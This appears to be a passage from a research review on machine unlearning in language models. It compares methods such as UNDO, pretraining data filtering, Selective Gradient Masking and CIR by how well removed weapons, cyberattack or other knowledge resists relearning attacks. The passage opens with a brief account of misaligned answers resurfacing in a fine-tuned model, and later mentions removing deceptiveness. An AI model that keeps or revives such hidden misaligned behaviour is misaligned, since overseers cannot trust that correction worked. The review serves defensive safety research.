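The clearest way to tell whether a behaviour was retained or relearned is to keep the weights fixed. Dubiński and colleagues changed only the formatting instruction, so the model could not have learned anything between the two tests. The misaligned answers must have come from what its weights already held. The original GPT-4o's clean results show that the instruction alone was not enough to produce them. Rounding the weights would be a similar test, as it was for the Harry Potter books.

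As with facts, the speed at which a behaviour returns during further training should be compared with how quickly a comparison model acquires it. The comparison model should start with the same score as the unlearned model and have had the same amount of earlier training on text that looks similar but lacks the harmful content. A return during neutral training is better evidence that the behaviour survived unlearning than a return during harmful training, provided the comparison model does not change in the same way.

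Deeb and Roger's retraining test is hard to apply to values because it requires items that cannot be inferred from one another. A value applies to many situations, so a model retrained to be dishonest in half of them could learn to be dishonest in the rest.

An experiment could avoid this problem by using two unrelated preferences. Researchers would teach one group of models to recommend trains over planes and ceramic pans over metal ones, and a second group to recommend trains over planes and metal pans over ceramic ones. They would then train both groups until they showed neither preference, retrain them only to recommend trains, and ask about pans. If the first group went back to ceramic and the second to metal, the retraining could not explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups. Preferences about pans may be as isolated as random birthdays, so the researchers should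 repeat the experiment with a priority that affects many tasks, such as speed over thoroughness.

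## Methods that try to remove the trace itself

If removed behaviours return because a trace of them survives, destroying that trace should have a longer-lasting effect than hiding it. Preventing the trace from forming should work better still. The methods available to a developer depend largely on timing, because the most reliable ones have to start before the network has learned the unwanted content.

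### Damaging a network and rebuilding it

Lee and colleagues found that a network trained to match an oracle's outputs relearned quickly if it started from the old weights, but not if it started from random ones. They therefore tried unlearning first and then training a randomly initialised network to copy the unlearned network's outputs, a procedure known as distillation. If the unlearned network gives uninformative answers about the forbidden subject, the copy can learn little about it, even if the old weights still contain that knowledge.

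This needs very little labelling, because the unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data and the copying used unlabelled text. In the small Korean and arithmetic models, the copies relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the unlearned originals, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Copying works less well when the unlearning step goes badly. In arithmetic, RMU left the original with 62% accuracy on the retained skill and 6.8% on the removed one, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt, which trains a network to give every word fragment the same probability on forbidden text. The RMU copy also resisted relearning less well.

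Training a copy from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned network instead of discarding it. If $\theta_s$ are the unlearned weights and $N$ are random weights like those of a new network, the damaged weights are

$$\theta_d=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_s+\alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random value. UNDO then trains the damaged network to copy the undamaged one until it regains 95% of its performance on the retain set or has seen all the pretraining data once.

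More damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues measure resistance as

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the removed skill after relearning. If relearning takes the unlearned network to 60%, a model trained on filtered data to 20% and the UNDO network to 30%, the score is 0.75. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

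Like the noise and distance methods for image classifiers, UNDO moves the weights a long way. But the random noise seems to matter less than the shrinking. Changing $\beta$ had little effect at most values of $\alpha$, and shrinking alone could work. This is puzzling, because shrinking every weight by the same fraction preserves the pattern among them. Lee and colleagues think that damaging the whole network is what matters. The repair may also remove much of the trace, since it strengthens only what appears in the undamaged network's answers.

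The evidence is weaker for knowledge from real pretraining. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, UNDO slowed the relearning of weapons knowledge but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in its pretraining.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

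Developers can avoid having to remove a subject from a model by filtering it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of all documents. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

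The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subject. They resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection provided by circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on forbidden text, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject because they had no trace to revive.

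Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the facts but answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breakers made models worse at using the abstract, so they are a useful addition to filtering. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

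O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject late in training. This gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised scores on the forbidden subject. They suspect that the false texts made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions. Because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of the test, they also used a subset that left out questions other models could answer from the options alone.

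### Storing knowledge where developers can delete it

A filter inevitably misses some documents, and the model learns from them. Gradient routing lets the network learn everything but directs forbidden knowledge into a part that developers can delete. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the share of the gradient routed to that part varied from word to word. "Tree" was common in the stories to be forgotten and almost absent from the others, so all of its gradient was routed there. "Bird" appeared in both, and less than half of its gradient was routed.

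Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. In each layer of a model with 254 million weights, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Training treated text in three ways:

- Text labelled as forbidden changed only the reserved weights.
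- On text labelled as safe, the network ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learned to work without them.
- Unlabelled text could change all the weights.

After training, Shilov and colleagues deleted the knowledge by setting the reserved weights to zero. They tested this on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model then needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

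| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking therefore resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did, while preserving more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Some of this resistance may arise because the masked model is weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to make them equally weak. In that comparison, the masked model's later relearning resembled that of the weakly filtered model.

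Unlabelled documents did surprisingly little harm. Once the reserved weights hold most of the network's knowledge of a subject, new text on that subject mostly changes those weights too, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the forbidden content. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Less knowledge leaked into the other weights as models grew, but the largest model in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

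The method needs about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, and developers must choose which subject to remove before training starts. A single training run gives them two models, one that keeps the knowledge, for trusted researchers, and one without it. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like data filtering, to offer weaker protection when a prompt supplies the missing information.

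### Changing only what is specific to a fact

Developers need a way to remove a fact from a trained model without disturbing everything around it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that ordinary unlearning does this badly. The weight changes for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" were 84% similar to those for unlearning "The capital of Spain is Madrid". Most of the change therefore affected what the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital or the form of the sentence. Retraining on other capitals would repair this shared damage and so restore the fact about Paris.

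A layer's weight update is the product of the activations entering it and the gradients flowing back into it. CIR subtracts the most common directions from both before multiplying them. For an activation $a$, with average direction $m$ and further common directions $v_i$, all of length 1, it calculates

$$a'=a-(a\cdot m)\,m,\qquad a_{\text{specific}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

Suppose the activation is $(10,1,0)$ for France and $(10,0,1)$ for Spain. These are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, so an update for one would strongly affect the other. Subtracting the shared first component leaves $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are at right angles. Sondej and Yang removed the average and 24 other common directions from the activations, and 36 common directions from the gradients.

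They applied CIR to Llama-3.1-8B and stopped when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, which took one to three seconds per fact on a single processor. After retraining on other facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test, the lasting fall in accuracy was 80 times as large as with the next-best method on biology questions and 30 times as large on cyberattack questions. These ratios are large mostly because the other methods achieved so little. Accuracy can fall by only a few dozen percentage points before it reaches chance, so a factor of 80 means that the next-best method's lasting reduction was less than one point.

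The results of Xiao and colleagues are easier to interpret. CIR and MLP Breaking reduced accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 22.1%, and retraining raised it only to 29.7%, a little above chance. Retraining restored more of the cyberattack knowledge.

Sondej and Yang also found a simple rule for predicting how much would return. Across 50 unlearning runs, retraining never raised accuracy above the level it had fallen to when unlearning had worsened general performance by 0.1%. But they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models or data.

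CIR is likely to leave some of the target behind. In a smaller Llama model, the update for unlearning the Paris fact in English was only 16% similar to the update in Russian and 4% similar to the one in Portuguese. These updates came from ordinary unlearning, and a more selective method might transfer even less between languages. CIR also assumes that common directions are irrelevant to the target. This is reasonable for an obscure fact but not for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which may involve directions that appear in many kinds of text.

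*BLADE* shows that a method can score well after unlearning and still fall far short of lasting removal. The method alternates between raising the model's uncertainty about each word fragment to be forgotten, up to 70% of the maximum, and repairing the knowledge the model should keep. It was tested on a Llama model with three billion weights that had to forget 1% of its facts about invented authors. Another language model judged leaked facts, retained accuracy and fluency, and gave it 0.970 out of 1. Its score on the benchmark's standard measure, which is based on probabilities and word overlap, was 0.846.

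After a single pass of retraining on the forget set, the standard score fell by an average of 69% across two models and three sizes of forget set. A fall of that size would lower a score of 0.846 to about 0.26. The high score before retraining is also a poor sign of removal, because the model gave the removed answers an average probability of almost zero, compared with 18% for a retrained model. It also sometimes replied with meaningless strings, which would reveal to a user that something had been removed.

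BLADE freezes the original weights and puts all its changes in small added matrices. Switching off the matrices restores the original model, so mistakes are easy to undo, but the trace is fully intact. The arrangement also saves memory. Unlearning a tenth of the authors took 13 gigabytes and 38 minutes with BLADE, compared with 47 gigabytes and 24 minutes with NPO.

### Whether lasting removal can be cheap

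The distillation results have led to a pessimistic argument about unlearning in dense networks, where most weights take part in most calculations. Training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights end up supporting many abilities. An ability therefore depends on the whole arrangement and has no separate part to cut out. Removing it means rearranging the shared structure, which takes more compute the more has to change. Methods that use little compute barely move the weights, so retraining only has to reconnect the old structure to the answers. On this view, lasting removal requires heavy damage, though even that may not be enough, and the search for a lasting method that uses little compute may be misguided.

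Oracle matching is the best evidence that removing the trace takes about as much computation as retraining, since even perfect outputs left the trace in place. But that experiment trained the network only on outputs, so it does not rule out a method that uses less computation by acting on the right internal directions. CIR appears to be one. It takes a few seconds of computation per fact, far less than retraining, and little came back on biology questions. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays are another counterexample, because simple gradient ascent removed them with little recovery.

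A narrower version of the argument is consistent with these results. Korean and multiplication are broad skills that involve much of a small network, while the counterexamples are separate facts. A fact can have its own rare directions even if the network reads them through shared machinery. Lasting removal may therefore be easy for a list of facts and hard for a skill or a value. Sondej and Yang tested at most a few hundred facts, and securing a whole field such as virology would require orders of magnitude more.

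There is also reason to doubt that CIR has removed the facts it appears to remove. Deeb and Roger's test can miss facts that are hidden separately, and CIR might hide facts this way because it is designed to avoid shared damage. A stricter test would measure savings on each removed fact, with a control like Zhou's. Finding none would be strong evidence against the pessimistic argument, at least for facts.

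The argument does not apply to gradient masking, because this method changes how the network learns. It reserves weights for one subject during training, so that subject shares fewer weights with others. However, developers have to anticipate before training what they will want to delete.

### What brains cannot do

The most reliable methods can't be used on a brain. Nobody can raise a person again without a particular experience, or train fresh tissue to reproduce a brain's answers. Teaching resembles distillation because pupils learn only what their teacher expresses, but it leaves the teacher's memories unchanged.

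ECT is a little like the first half of UNDO, because it disturbs many memories without targeting a particular one. UNDO can damage the network severely because an intact copy supplies the right answers throughout the repair. Patients who lose memories after ECT can relearn them only from other people and written records, which cover a small part of what they once knew.

Labelling engram cells and gradient masking both identify a small set of units connected with a memory, but labelling does not keep the memory out of other cells. CIR is closer to disrupting reconsolidation, which researchers hope can change one existing memory and spare its neighbours. With CIR, researchers can calculate which directions the neighbours share, whereas a drug given after a reminder relies on the reminder to make the right memory vulnerable.

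### What "lasting" can mean

Any network that can still learn will learn the removed subject if trained on it enough, even if it never knew the subject before. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) defines a measure of how long relearning takes and proves that it has an upper limit in a simple case, gradient descent on a loss that is smooth and curves upwards in every direction. The limit depends on the loss on the forget set and on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

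A standard result for losses of this kind shows why. If $\Delta_0$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum and $\Delta$ is the excess that the attacker will accept, gradient descent with a suitable step size needs at most about

$$T=\kappa\ln\frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta}$$

steps. With $\kappa=100$, reducing the excess a hundredfold takes at most about 460 steps. Starting from an excess ten times as high adds only 230, while a condition number ten times as high raises the total to 4,600. Making removed text ever less probable, as gradient ascent does, may therefore buy little extra protection. Changes along slow directions could buy much more. Real networks do not meet the conditions of the proof, so the formula is only a guide.

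A more useful standard for "lasting" removal is that the model relearns the content no faster than a model that never learned it. In the Wikipedia experiment, Selective Gradient Masking did as well by this standard as the strict filter, and RMU fell far short. If a model relearned even more slowly than one that never learned the content, that would not mean more had been removed, though the slower relearning might still be useful against misuse.

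Researchers who claim lasting removal of dangerous knowledge also need to specify the attack they tested, including its data, number of steps and computing power. Layered Unlearning, for example, withstood retraining on one part of its forget set but not on another. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a well-funded group could easily use more computing power than that.

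For personal data, the number of steps needed to relearn deleted records matters little, because someone who already has those records learns nothing new by training a model on them. The risk is that training on other people's records will bring back the deleted ones, which Deeb and Roger's test measures directly.
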